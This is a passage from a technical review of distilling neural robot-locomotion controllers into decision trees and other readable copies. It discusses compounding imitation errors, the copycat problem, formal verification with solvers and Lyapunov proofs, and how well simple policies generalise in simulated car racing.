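The same paper also proves a more encouraging theorem. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in all directions around its usual path, and both expert and copy are smooth, the limit on plain cloning's execution error grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than exponentially. A smooth copy that is accurate throughout this range of states must also respond to small deviations roughly as the expert does. In the two-system example, recordings with some variation in p would show which correction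 is right. The theorem does not cover a push that sends the robot far outside this range.

### Do the theorems apply to distilled gaits?

These theorems do not apply directly to Acero and Li's copies. Acero and Li get actions from the expert throughout training, whereas the theorems assume that the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. The result for stable systems also assumes smooth copies, but the output of a tree changes in jumps, as does that of an EBM built from lookup tables. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a jagged controller can escape their construction, but the one they describe relies on a carefully designed pattern of alternating responses, which fitting a tree would produce only by luck.

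In distillation, the learner may also know how the system moves, which the theorems rule out. It can then consider only copies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this avoids the problem, though it may take a lot of computation. Researchers who distil a gait usually have the simulator in which the expert learned, but a simulator that lacks the payload or the slippery floor does not show how the robot moves under those conditions.

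It is less clear whether a walking robot is a stable or an unstable system. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out that a low-level controller that tracks position commands makes a robot's response to them stable. They mean commands for the position of a robot's hand. A quadruped's PD controllers similarly stabilize its joints' response to commands, but no motor holds the trunk upright. A robot that freezes its joint targets mid-bound will probably fall, so the faster gaits seem closer to the unstable case.

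Zhang and colleagues also explain why a robust expert does not guarantee a robust copy. An expert that recovers from every limited disturbance would also recover from limited errors in its own actions. But the copy's errors have no fixed limit because they can grow as the robot moves further from the expert's path, so the expert's stability protects the copy only while those errors stay small.

The theorems prove that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from robot arms in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They studied why imitating robots often do better when they carry out several actions before looking again, an advantage many researchers attribute to compounding errors. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, steps to reduce compounding errors had much less effect than switching to a demonstrator that did not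 rely on memory, so compounding was real but not the main problem. This is only weak evidence about how much compounding matters in distillation, where the expert is usually a network with the same inputs as the copy and hidden memory is therefore not an issue.

### Copies that lean on their last action

Imitation learning has a well-known failure in which a copy closely matches the expert's actions but controls badly. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call it the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes for many steps and then accelerates when the light turns green. A copy that always repeats the driver's previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the driver switches, but it never sets off when it drives by itself.

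The same arithmetic applies to legs. Suppose an expert swings a joint smoothly back and forth every half-second, or 25 steps at 50 Hz. A copy that only repeats the previous target has an R² of 0.94 on recordings of that joint. The score is high because the recordings supply the expert's previous target at each step, and that target is always close to the next one. If the copy controlled the joint by itself, it would receive its own previous target instead, and the joint would never move.

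Wen and colleagues tested for the problem on six simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each copy received the joint positions from two successive steps, which were enough to infer roughly what the last action had been. On all six robots, the copies' actions were easier to predict from their earlier actions than the experts' actions were from theirs. One walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action when it should have bent.

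The researchers also trained a version that discards information about the previous action unless it helps predict the next one. The table compares this version with the ordinary copy on the hopper, where the expert earned a reward of 1,780.

| Hopper controller | Mean squared error on expert's actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 0.00089 | 293 |
| Version that discards the previous action | 0.00948 | 683 |

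The version with about ten times the error earned more than twice the reward, so choosing between the two by fidelity would have meant picking the worse controller.

DAgger greatly reduces the problem because it also trains the copy on states that the copy's own actions lead to. The walker's reward rose from 592 to only 701 with 100 queries to the expert, but to 2,170 with 1,000 queries, close to the expert's 2,428.

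Researchers disagree about the cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which gave the problem its name, showed that giving a copy more information can make it perform worse. The paper's explanation is that the copy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. Spencer and colleagues argue that the learner in these experiments could see every relevant variable, so no hidden variable misled it. In their view, the copy relies on an input that predicts well in the recordings but whose distribution changes as soon as the copy takes control. Their account fits distilled gaits better, since a walking expert often has its previous action among its own inputs, and using that input is therefore not a mistake in itself.

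*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still describes this family of failures as "a standing hazard of imitation learning", with DAgger as the general but resource-intensive remedy. *BPP* (2026) lists these failures among the reasons giving robots a longer history of observations often makes imitation worse.

This problem may also affect distilled gaits, though that is an inference. Acero and Li's boosted trees rely heavily on the previous action, so the conditions for it exist. But these copies learned through a form of DAgger and could walk without the expert, which rules out the crude form, in which the robot merely repeats its previous action. They could still have a milder form, in which the copy walks well but responds too weakly to a push.

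### The humanoid that matched its reference most closely

*Predictive Style Matching* (Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) compares how closely a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, imitates human movement with how often it falls. Three kinds of controller trained with the same basic reward for walking and the same random variation and pushes. The first kind received only the basic reward. The second kind, the tracking controllers, also earned reward for matching a recording of human movement pose by pose. The third kind, trained with predictive style matching, earned extra reward for matching the upper-body posture and gait that a separate model predicted from the robot's current leg movements and commands.

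The researchers first measured how closely each controller's upper body followed the human recordings in undisturbed simulated walking. They then repeated the runs with pushes and sudden velocity changes.

| Controller | Distance from human upper-body motion | Falls under disturbance | Time to regain commanded speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reward only | 2.41 | 4.1% | about 0.9 s |
| Tracking | Lowest of the three | 21.5% | 1.80 s |
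| Predictive style matching | 0.31 | 4.4% | about 0.9 s |

The tracking controllers matched the reference most closely but fell about five times as often as the others. They did worst under sideways pushes, where the poses needed for recovery differ most from normal walking. Nedelchev and colleagues think the recorded poses conflicted with the ones the robot needed to regain its balance. Training with pushes did not remove the conflict.

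This is a reason not to judge robustness by resemblance in normal walking, but it is only indirect evidence about distillation. The tracking controllers imitated recordings of movement, which do not change when the robot is pushed. An expert network changes its actions after a push, so a copy that matched it closely during recoveries would learn to recover too. The third controller's results support this distinction. Its targets depended on what the robot was doing, and it fell almost as rarely as the controller with only the basic reward while moving far more like a human.

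## The case for proving the copy safe in its own right

In the first two views, a copy's quality depends on how well it can replace its expert. In the third, the expert is only a means of finding a good controller, and the two aren't compared once training is over. If the controller is simple enough to write down, engineers can combine it with the equations that describe the robot and work out whether the robot can fall.

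The one-variable machine from the last section shows why proving the copy safe is useful. Neither R² nor DAgger could reveal the copy's weakness, but a line of algebra on the copy's rule gave its whole region of attraction, every lean below 4.5, without any test pushes.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extended this kind of check to learned controllers. Its method, VIPER, distils a neural network into a decision tree small enough to verify.

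### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

VIPER is a version of DAgger. Ordinary DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad, whereas VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action could cost more. It takes the costs from the expert's Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action now and following the expert afterwards:

weight of a state = value of the expert's action − value of the worst action

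The weight is close to zero when every action leads to much the same future, and large when one wrong action loses all future reward. VIPER then runs the same rounds as DAgger, except that before fitting each new tree, it draws a new training set from all the data so far, choosing states in proportion to their weight.

Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the copy that matches the expert's decisions more often is the worse one. With numbers filled in, the example has a corridor with ten squares on each side of the start. The expert walks to the left end and then steps down to collect a reward of 33. The right end holds a reward of 32.5. A copy that always goes left matches the expert in ten of its eleven decisions, but it misses the step down and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right never matches the expert and earns 32.5. The first copy scores better if we count disagreements,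 but the second scores better if we add up the reward lost through each copy's choices.

VIPER's weights only approximate that sum, because they use the worst available action instead of the one the copy would take. They would not help in this corridor, because stepping down too early ends the run with no reward, so every square on the way has the same weight. A similar problem could arise in walking, where some extreme set of joint targets would probably topple the robot from almost any state.

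The weights did help in the video game Pong, where many actions make no difference until the ball is close. The smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes (counting both tests and end points) with VIPER and 7,967 with plain DAgger. Smaller trees are also faster to verify.

### Turning a tree into constraints

A decision tree gives the same action for every state that reaches the same leaf (end point). If the machine's next state is a linear function of its current state, the tree and machine together follow a single linear rule for each leaf. An engineer can write these rules as conditions and use a solver to search for a starting state that leads to failure under them. The solver either finds such a state or proves that none exists.

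The same approach works for a neural network in principle, but the solver then has to consider which of the network's units are active. Bastani and colleagues compared the tree with a network on a simple property, how far a state in Pong can shift before the controller changes its action. For the tree, the solver took under 3 seconds on each of five states. For the network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour.

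The researchers then tried to prove that a tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a frictionless box and the controller slides a paddle along the bottom. The tree had 31 nodes and earned the maximum reward. To cover a game of any length, they tried to show that a ball starting in the top half always returns there within 40 steps.

The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so the tree had lost a safe behaviour in the copying even though its score was perfect. It remained unknown whether the network had failures of its own.

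The readable tree made the fault easy to repair. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose badly and added one test at the top to select a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also fixed the fault. For each repair, the solver proved in less than 5 seconds that the controller never loses. This is the best evidence for the third view because the proof confirmed the removal of a defect that neither fidelity nor reward had shown.

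### Staying up without being stable

Bastani and colleagues also distilled a controller for balancing a pole on a moving cart into a decision tree. The system has four state variables: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. The tree had one test and two actions, and it earned full reward. Using a linear approximation of the cart's motion, the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for ten steps if every variable starts within 0.05 of zero. The researchers describe this as a toy version of proving that a walking robot never falls.

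They next tried to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright. Neither the tree nor its neural expert was stable, although both earned full reward, because the reward required only that the pole not fall too far. A tree with two fixed actions can easily have this flaw. For example, a tree could control the one-variable machine by applying −0.9 when x is positive and +0.9 otherwise. If the lean starts between −1 and 1, it stays in that range but never settles at zero, because the tree pushes at full strength on every step. Even a perfect copy of the expert would have been unstable, because the expert was.

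The researchers therefore replaced the expert with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, which calculates its actions from the equations of the cart instead of learning them by trial and error. The new copy was again a three-node tree, but each leaf held a linear formula instead of a fixed action.

The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the upright position, positive everywhere else and decreases as the system moves, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If V decreases at every non-upright state where it is below some level, then every state below that level leads back to upright. For the one-variable copy, V = x² decreases at each step when x is between −4.5 and 4.5, which matches the region found earlier.

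With four variables, nobody can check every state individually. Sum-of-squares programming avoids this by rewriting an expression as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². A computer searches for a similar rewriting that proves V decreases. For the cart-pole tree, the search took 3.9 seconds, and the resulting proof covers a region that includes every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero.

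For the pole's angle, 0.03 radians is about 1.7 degrees. Xu and Tran's stronger controller rebalanced a real pole after taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees, so the guaranteed box is small by practical standards. However, the two carts differ, and the proven region may extend further in some directions. The proof also applies to a polynomial approximation of the cart's motion.

This result is weaker support for distillation than it first appears. The proof covers only the leaf that contains the upright position, where the tree is a linear controller. It also requires the state to stay in that leaf while returning to upright, which a state near the leaf's edge might not do. The experiment shows that a simple controller can have a provable region of attraction, but the neural expert was no longer involved, and the stability came from a classical controller designed to provide it.

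Bastani and colleagues came closest to legged locomotion with a tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but they did not verify it. The tree earned a reward of 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189, using 9,757 nodes, about 4,900 of them leaves. Ringer and Tokic's much smaller HalfCheetah tree kept far less of its expert's reward. This fits their suspicion that the size limit was the cause, but their expert scored more than twice as high as Bastani and colleagues' network and may have been harder to copy.

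### Following boxes of states

Reachability analysis works out every state that a system could be in after one step, two steps and so on. The two-action tree on the one-variable machine gives a short example:

| Lean at the start | Action | Lean after one step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | +0.9 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 to 0.3 |

Both new ranges lie inside the original range of −1 to 1, so the same is true after any number of steps. The two calculations therefore cover infinitely many starting points.

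With more variables, the ranges become boxes, which rarely fit back inside the starting box so neatly. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tracks these boxes step by step. It cuts each box along the tree's tests so that every piece has a single action. It then applies the equations of motion to each piece, encloses the result in a new box and discards any box that lies inside another with the same action. If no box leaves the permitted region, it repeats the process.

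An enclosing box contains every state the system can reach and usually some it cannot, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. For a single step, the median excess was at most 0.02% of a box's width. The excess builds up over many steps because a box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf produces an extra piece with a different action. When König and colleagues took the part of the starting box that led to a first violation and split it into 16 smaller boxes, the violation came later or disappeared in 16 of 21 cases.

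VESPA also uses the violations to improve the controller, by tracing each violating box back to earlier states and starting half of the new training runs there. The trees learned directly from reward, using a method called SYMPOL, so the main experiment does not test distillation. It is still the third view taken to its conclusion, because a tree that meets its safety condition does not have to resemble another controller.

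König and colleagues tried the method on two small tasks. In CartPole, the pole must not tip past 12 degrees and the cart must stay on its track for 200 steps. In MountainCar, which has two state variables, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to reach a hilltop within 200 steps. The comparison runs had the same amount of extra training but always started from the usual states.

| | CartPole: average steps proved safe | MountainCar: controllers proved to reach the goal from every start |
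|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 63.8 | 0 of 12 |
| Extra training from the usual states | at least 85.2 | 46 of 60 |
| Extra training with VESPA | at least 92.7 | 53 of 60 |

The MountainCar result is a success by the third view's standard, but the CartPole result is more mixed. At 50 steps a second, 93 steps last less than two seconds, and no controller reached the target of 200. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs, even though the task has only four state variables. Average reward also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues think reward probably fell because the extra training stopped each run at step 200, while the reward counted up to 500 steps.

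They also used VIPER to distill 21 CartPole trees from neural experts, and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of the trees, they found runs that failed, so those trees are unsafe. One of these trees had near-maximal reward and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding a failure. The same tree passes the ten-step check that Bastani and colleagues used.

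A failure this rare might not matter when nothing disturbs the robot, but pushes can make it reach otherwise rare states more often. The sampling also covered only the usual small range of starting states. The study did not test whether the neural experts failed from the same states, so it is unclear how many of the failures came from copying.

### Converting the network exactly

Some networks can be converted into a tree without any loss. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For a given set of active units, meaning those that pass on a positive number, the whole network is a linear formula. A tree can therefore test which units are active and apply the corresponding formula. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* that their version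 of this conversion gives the same action as the network for every possible input.

Their smallest example has one hidden unit, which outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network scores three actions and picks the one with the highest score. Action 1 always scores 0.001, action 2 always scores 0, and action 3 scores whatever the hidden unit outputs. The equivalent tree first tests whether x is above 0, and picks action 1 if it isn't. Otherwise, it tests whether x is above 0.001, and picks action 3 if it is and action 1 if it isn't. The tree has no leaf for action 2 because that action never has the highest score.

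This kind of copy keeps everything the expert does in unfamiliar states, including its mistakes. It can also make verification faster, and Chang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 21 times on MountainCar and 2 times on CartPole. But when they gave the solver all the time steps at once, it could not finish verifying any CartPole controller within 60,000 seconds (about 17 hours) for runs longer than ten steps.

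The drawback is that the tree may be very large. Chang and colleagues prove an upper limit on its number of leaves, and the number of inputs appears in that limit as an exponent. For a network with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 8 units and 2 actions, the limit is about 53,000 leaves. For a network the size of Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's, with 48 inputs and layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, it is more than 10^150. The real tree could be far smaller than the limit, but there is no evidence that it would be small enough to store.

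Such a tree would also be hard to read. Each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, so a single test for the Go1 could involve 48 weights. Chang and colleagues propose using the tree for verification and leaving the network in control, so the controller itself would not be readable. The published method also covers only controllers that choose between separate actions. To output joint targets, the tree would need a formula in each leaf, and networks with smooth activation functions have no exact equivalent tree of this kind.

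An ordinary, approximate copy cannot transfer its proof to the network so easily. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the controllers of simulated drones that share a 20-by-20 grid. The trees chose the same move as the networks 97.9% of the time. Analysis of the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3% per run, using estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. A worst-case limit for the networks adds the 2.1% disagreement once for each of the 200 steps:

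0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

No probability exceeds 1, so this limit is uninformative. It would fall below 1% only if the trees agreed with the networks at least 99.9965% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal instead ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. That result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the networks are safe. A proof about an approximate copy protects the robot only if the copy controls it.

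### What a proof takes for granted

A proof holds only for a particular model of the robot, a set of starting states and a set of possible disturbances, so it does not cover disturbances outside that set. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), for example, includes a set of allowed disturbances in its definition of the states that a system can reach.

Much depends on that set, as the one-variable machine shows. The next table gives, for each controller, the largest range of leans on either side of upright that the machine is guaranteed never to leave once inside, whatever the jolts at each step.

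| Largest possible jolt per step | Copy's guaranteed range | Expert's guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 4.5 | Below 10 |
| 0.2 | Up to 3.5 | Up to 9 |
| 0.7 | Up to 1 | Up to 6.5 |

If jolts can exceed 0.7, the copy has no guaranteed range, while the expert has one for jolts up to about 1.55. An engineer who left out the jolts would have a correct proof that greatly overstated the copy's safety in use.

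Some disturbances are easier to include in such a proof than others. A brief push moves the robot to a new state, so a proof that starts from a large set of states covers any push that leaves the robot within that set. A payload changes the equations of motion, so the proof has to allow for a range of masses. A faulty sensor makes the controller's input differ from the robot's true state, so the proof must represent the two separately. The cart-pole proofs by Bastani and colleagues and by König and colleagues do not include payloads, sensor errors or pushes during the run.

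Unfamiliar conditions therefore remain a problem, but the gaps are now in the model rather than the training data. This is an advantage because engineers can read the model's assumptions and change them, although someone still has to think of a condition before it can be added. Farooq and Iqbal, for instance, assume that the drones start at random positions, so their result does not cover drones that start in a cluster. A user who expects clusters can add those starts to the model and repeat the analysis without making a new copy.

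### From four state variables to a quadruped

The successful proofs above involve two to five state variables, while the Go1 has 36. The table shows how two calculations grow with the number of variables. The first divides each variable into ten intervals and checks every combination. The second is a sum-of-squares proof that uses polynomials of the same degree as in the cart-pole example and requires the solver to fill in a large matrix.

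| System | State variables | Combinations to check | Separate entries in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10,000 | about 2,500 |
| Usual upper limit for sum-of-squares | 10 | 10 billion | about 500,000 |
| Go1 | 36 | 10^36 | about 4.2 billion |

A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need more than 10^19 years for the Go1. Some methods avoid checking most combinations, but the table also leaves some things out. For example, a copy that uses its previous action as an input has 12 more variables, because its next movement also depends on that action.

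Changing contact with the ground makes the analysis even harder. Each of the four feet can be on or off the ground, which gives 16 combinations, each with its own equations of motion. If a foot on the ground can either grip or slip, there are 81 combinations. A box of possible states may include some in which a foot has landed and others in which it has not, so the analysis has to follow both cases.

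Handling even one kind of contact takes several steps, as Madabushi and colleagues show with a simplified two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. They start with a set of states around the walker's normal gait, calculate an outer limit on how that set spreads during a step, find every way it can meet the ground, and apply the sudden change in velocity at impact. If the result fits inside the original set, the walker can repeat the step forever. They leave open whether its gait returns to normal after a deviation.

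Neural controllers face the same limit as decision trees. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) identifies scale as the main obstacle to verifying whole runs. Most of the methods it reviews also assume that the system's dynamics are known or closely approximated. There are no standard benchmarks for whole runs, and the survey compares tools on small tasks such as CartPole, a lunar lander and aircraft collision avoidance. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) likewise leaves systems with many variables to future work.

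A readable copy removes only part of this difficulty, because the controller is simpler but the robot still has the same number of joints and feet. The copies that have walked are not especially simple either. Acero and Li used about 1,200 boosted trees, and if each has three levels of tests, an analysis has to cover about 8,400 tests. König and colleagues' method handles single trees, and they leave sums of trees to future work.

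The closest work to a certified quadruped controller still uses a neural network as the controller. In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) trained a Go1 robot to do a handstand on a moving platform. A second network learned a distance measure under which any two motions of the robot should steadily converge, and training penalised the controller wherever they did not. The real robot held its handstand within a circle of radius 0.8 metres in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, although its training had included no wind.

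That is impressive robustness, but the guarantee covers fewer conditions than the experiment. It holds only if the robot never leaves the region of states explored in training. It also assumes that the robot's motion changes smoothly, which is not true when a foot hits the ground. Training applied the penalty at sampled states, so a low penalty alone does not prove that the condition holds between them. The paper gives the controller's failure rate in simulation as 10% in the text and zero in a table. Both figures are far below those for the same kind of network trained without the penalty (89% and 99%).

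For now, an engineer with a readable quadruped controller can prove more modest properties. Marzari and colleagues describe checks on a single decision as the most mature kind of verification, and these checks need no model of the robot. With boosted trees, for example, adding up the largest value in each tree gives an upper limit on every joint target, whatever the sensor readings. An engineer could also prove that a one-degree error in measured lean never shifts a joint target by more than a set amount. Either proof would hold in unfamiliar states as well as familiar ones. But Marzari and colleagues point out that a controller can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, so neither proof would show that the robot stays on its feet.

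## Do simpler controllers cope better or worse outside their training data?

Engineers cannot yet prove that a readable quadruped controller keeps the robot upright, so they must predict or measure what it does in unfamiliar states. Supporters of simple controllers expect a short rule to carry over well because it is less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Critics reply that a rule fitted to ordinary walking has no basis for its output in other states. Neither view holds for every model, because a controller's form determines how its output continues beyond the data, but whether that output is suitable depends on the task. In the published comparisons, speed, inputs and reward often explain the results at least as well as form does.

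### Past the edge of the data

A decision tree's outermost leaf has no outer boundary, so if the data stop at a lean of 10 degrees, leans of 11 and 40 degrees reach the same leaf and produce the same output, provided the other inputs are equal. Boosted trees add up many such outputs, so their sum also stays constant. The curves of an EBM are lookup tables whose last entry covers everything beyond it, so they stay constant there too. This weakened the copy of the one-variable machine, whose correction stopped growing at a lean of 1. But a limited output is useful when the input is wrong. If a broken sensor reports a lean of 90 degrees, a tree's output is no stronger than it would be for the largest lean in its data.

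A linear policy has the same slope everywhere, so its correction doubles when the deviation doubles. This helps after a hard push but does harm when the deviation comes from a false sensor reading.

How a formula behaves outside its training data depends on its terms. A sine stays between −1 and 1, squares and cubes grow faster and faster as their input grows, and a division can produce a huge number when the divisor is close to zero. Acero and Li's formulas failed in ordinary walking, so their failure doesn't show whether unfamiliar disturbances would cause such extreme outputs.

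The output of a ReLU network follows a straight line far enough out in any one direction, because the set of active units stops changing. The slope comes from fitting the training data and may be wrong for the new states. Some networks also squash their final output so that it levels off at a fixed limit.

An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose an expert pushes back against a lean of x with a force of 2 × tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 2. The data cover leans between −1 and 1. The best-fitting formula made of x and x³ is

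force = 1.96x − 0.45x³

Within the training data, its error never exceeds 0.02 and its R² is above 0.999, compared with 0.995 for the best linear copy. The table compares the forces inside and outside the training data, assuming the trees are fine enough to match the expert inside that data and the ReLU network has learned the expert's slope at its edge.

| Lean | Expert | Trees or EBM | Linear | Formula | ReLU network |
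|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.52 | 3.37 | 0.32 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.52 | 5.06 | −6.27 | 3.20 |

At a lean of 3, the formula's force has changed sign and pushes the machine the way it is already falling. A motor limited to a force of 2 would cut the linear and ReLU forces to 2, almost exactly the expert's value, but the formula's force to −2, full power in the wrong direction. With this motor, the linear copy is among the closest to the expert outside the data, although it has the lowest fidelity inside it. A different expert would change the ranking. If the expert took a sideways step at any lean above 1.5, none of these copies would reproduce it.

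Cubed terms also appear in formulas that work. In *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024) evolved formulas for several control tasks, including one that moves a mass on a spring to a target. Part of the force in that formula is the negative cube of a variable that closely follows the position error plus the velocity, so doubling the deviation multiplies that part by eight. Here the cubed term has the right sign at every distance, but a real motor would soon reach its limit.

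### Familiar values in unfamiliar combinations

After a push, a robot's lean, rotation and foot positions may each stay within their usual ranges while the combination is new. A model that only adds up separate effects handles such combinations badly. Suppose the expert moves a hip by an extra 0.20 radians when the trunk leans left and the left foot is in the air, but not when only one of these is true. If the training data never contain both together, an additive copy learns that neither has an effect and omits the extra movement.

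Even if the combination makes up 1% of the data and the other three cases share the rest equally, the best additive fit moves the hip by only 0.017 radians. An EBM can correct this with a table for that pair of inputs, but 48 inputs form 1,128 pairs, and a table for two inputs cannot capture a reaction that depends on three. A tree can represent any combination through successive tests, though it needs examples to grow the right branch.

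### A tree that balances a pole without settling

The pole-balancing experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* shows that a tree's fixed outputs cause trouble even in familiar states. The neural expert keeps the pole almost still and close to vertical. Its copy is a decision tree trained on runs with random noise added to the expert's actions. Each test in an ordinary tree uses a single input, so the researchers added an input that combines two others, the pole's angle plus a constant times its rate of rotation. A single test can then detect a pole that is nearly upright but falling fast.

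The tree lasted through all 50 test episodes, but its rapid switching between fixed force levels kept the pole from coming to rest. When the pole is nearly upright, the right force is small and changes gradually. The tree's force levels are too coarse to match it, so they push the pole past upright. The pole spends most of its time near two angles, one on each side of upright.

The paper gives those two angles as about ±0.5 radians (29 degrees), but it also gives ±0.209 radians (12 degrees) as the limit beyond which an episode ends in failure. Both cannot be true, because a pole that swung to 0.5 radians would have failed every episode. A misplaced decimal point would explain the conflict, since ±0.05 is within the limit, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The true value matters because a wider swing leaves the pole less room to move after a push. A swing of 0.05 radians uses about a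 quarter of the permitted range, and a swing of 0.15 would use nearly three quarters.

According to the paper, the limited swing "mathematically proves" bounded-input, bounded-output stability, which means that every disturbance of limited size has an effect of limited size. Successful runs without pushes cannot establish this. Fifty successes do not even rule out occasional failure in undisturbed balancing, since a controller that fails in 5.8% of episodes still has a 5% chance of passing 50 in a row. The paper suggests smoothing the tree's output with a filter to reduce the switching, but a filter would also delay the response to a push, so it would need testing with pushes.

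### Racing programs on new tracks

Much of the evidence that simple controllers generalise better than networks comes from simulated car racing. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained neural drivers in the simulator TORCS and then searched for short programs that imitate them. The search tries different program structures, tunes their numerical parameters to match the network's actions, and regularly adds states that the program itself has reached to the data used for this matching, much as DAgger does. It is therefore a form of distillation, although it also uses reward to choose among candidates.

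One of the resulting programs controls acceleration with only two of the car's 29 sensors. Its target engine-speed reading is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 everywhere else. To reach the target, it uses a proportional-integral-derivative rule, which is the PD rule plus a term for accumulated error.

The networks completed laps of their training tracks faster than the programs did. On four tracks that neither had seen in training, the programs finished, but the networks from all three training runs crashed.

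A larger study found the same ranking but a smaller gap. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) trained programs, decision trees and networks on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, with 25 training runs for each. The programs finished a lap in at least half the runs on 10 of the 20 pairs of training and test tracks, the trees on 5 and the networks on 2.

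Eight of those pairs are unfair to the networks, because most networks had not learned to finish two of the five tracks, even when trained on them. On the other 12 pairs, the programs scored 5, the trees 3 and the networks 2. On the three remaining training tracks, the programs took 19% to 46% longer per lap than the networks. The trees were about as fast as the networks and generalised only slightly better. This suggests that slow driving helped more than readability.

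The programs and trees also had an advantage because their training began from a hand-written controller that was very slow and never crashed. When training began from trained networks instead, both the programs and the trees crashed in 68% and 92% of runs on the two hardest tracks, the same rates as the networks.

### The rerun with a cautious reward

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested whether speed explained the 2018 result. The reward in these experiments is the car's speed multiplied by

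β × cos(angle) − |sin(angle)| − |distance from the centre line|

where the angle is between the car and the track. The original studies set β to 1. A car that points 10 degrees off course and is 0.3 units from the centre line then earns 0.51 for each unit of speed, so it pays to go faster. Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5, which reduces the figure to 0.02. Speed is now worth almost nothing until the car has straightened up.

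The next table compares lap times in minutes and seconds. The percentages give the share of cautious networks that finished each new track, counting only those that had learned the training track.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
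| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The cautious networks drove more slowly in training and usually finished tracks they hadn't been trained on. They still used all 29 sensors and had thousands of parameters, so finishing new tracks didn't require a short program or a short list of inputs.

The rerun does not show that networks are as dependable as programs. Only 13 of 30 training runs produced a network that could lap G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 succeeded on Aalborg. Rajabpour and colleagues also took the figures for the programs and the original networks from the 2018 study instead of training them again, so other differences in training may have contributed to the results. They suspect the programs would lose their advantage if the search made them drive as fast as the networks, but did not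 test this.

Inputs mattered more in a second set of tasks, where an agent moves around a grid. Earlier networks that saw the whole grid had scored close to zero on all five tasks when the grid grew to 100 by 100 squares. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a small network that, like the programs, received only a few facts about the agent's immediate surroundings. The network also received its own last action. At the larger size, it scored perfectly on four of the five tasks, and the programs on two.

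The third task was leaving a parking space. When the space was tighter than in training, the programs' success rate fell from 26% to 16% and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. The programs' rate fell by far less, but it started much lower. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, while none of the 15 networks did.

### What the racing dispute implies for copies

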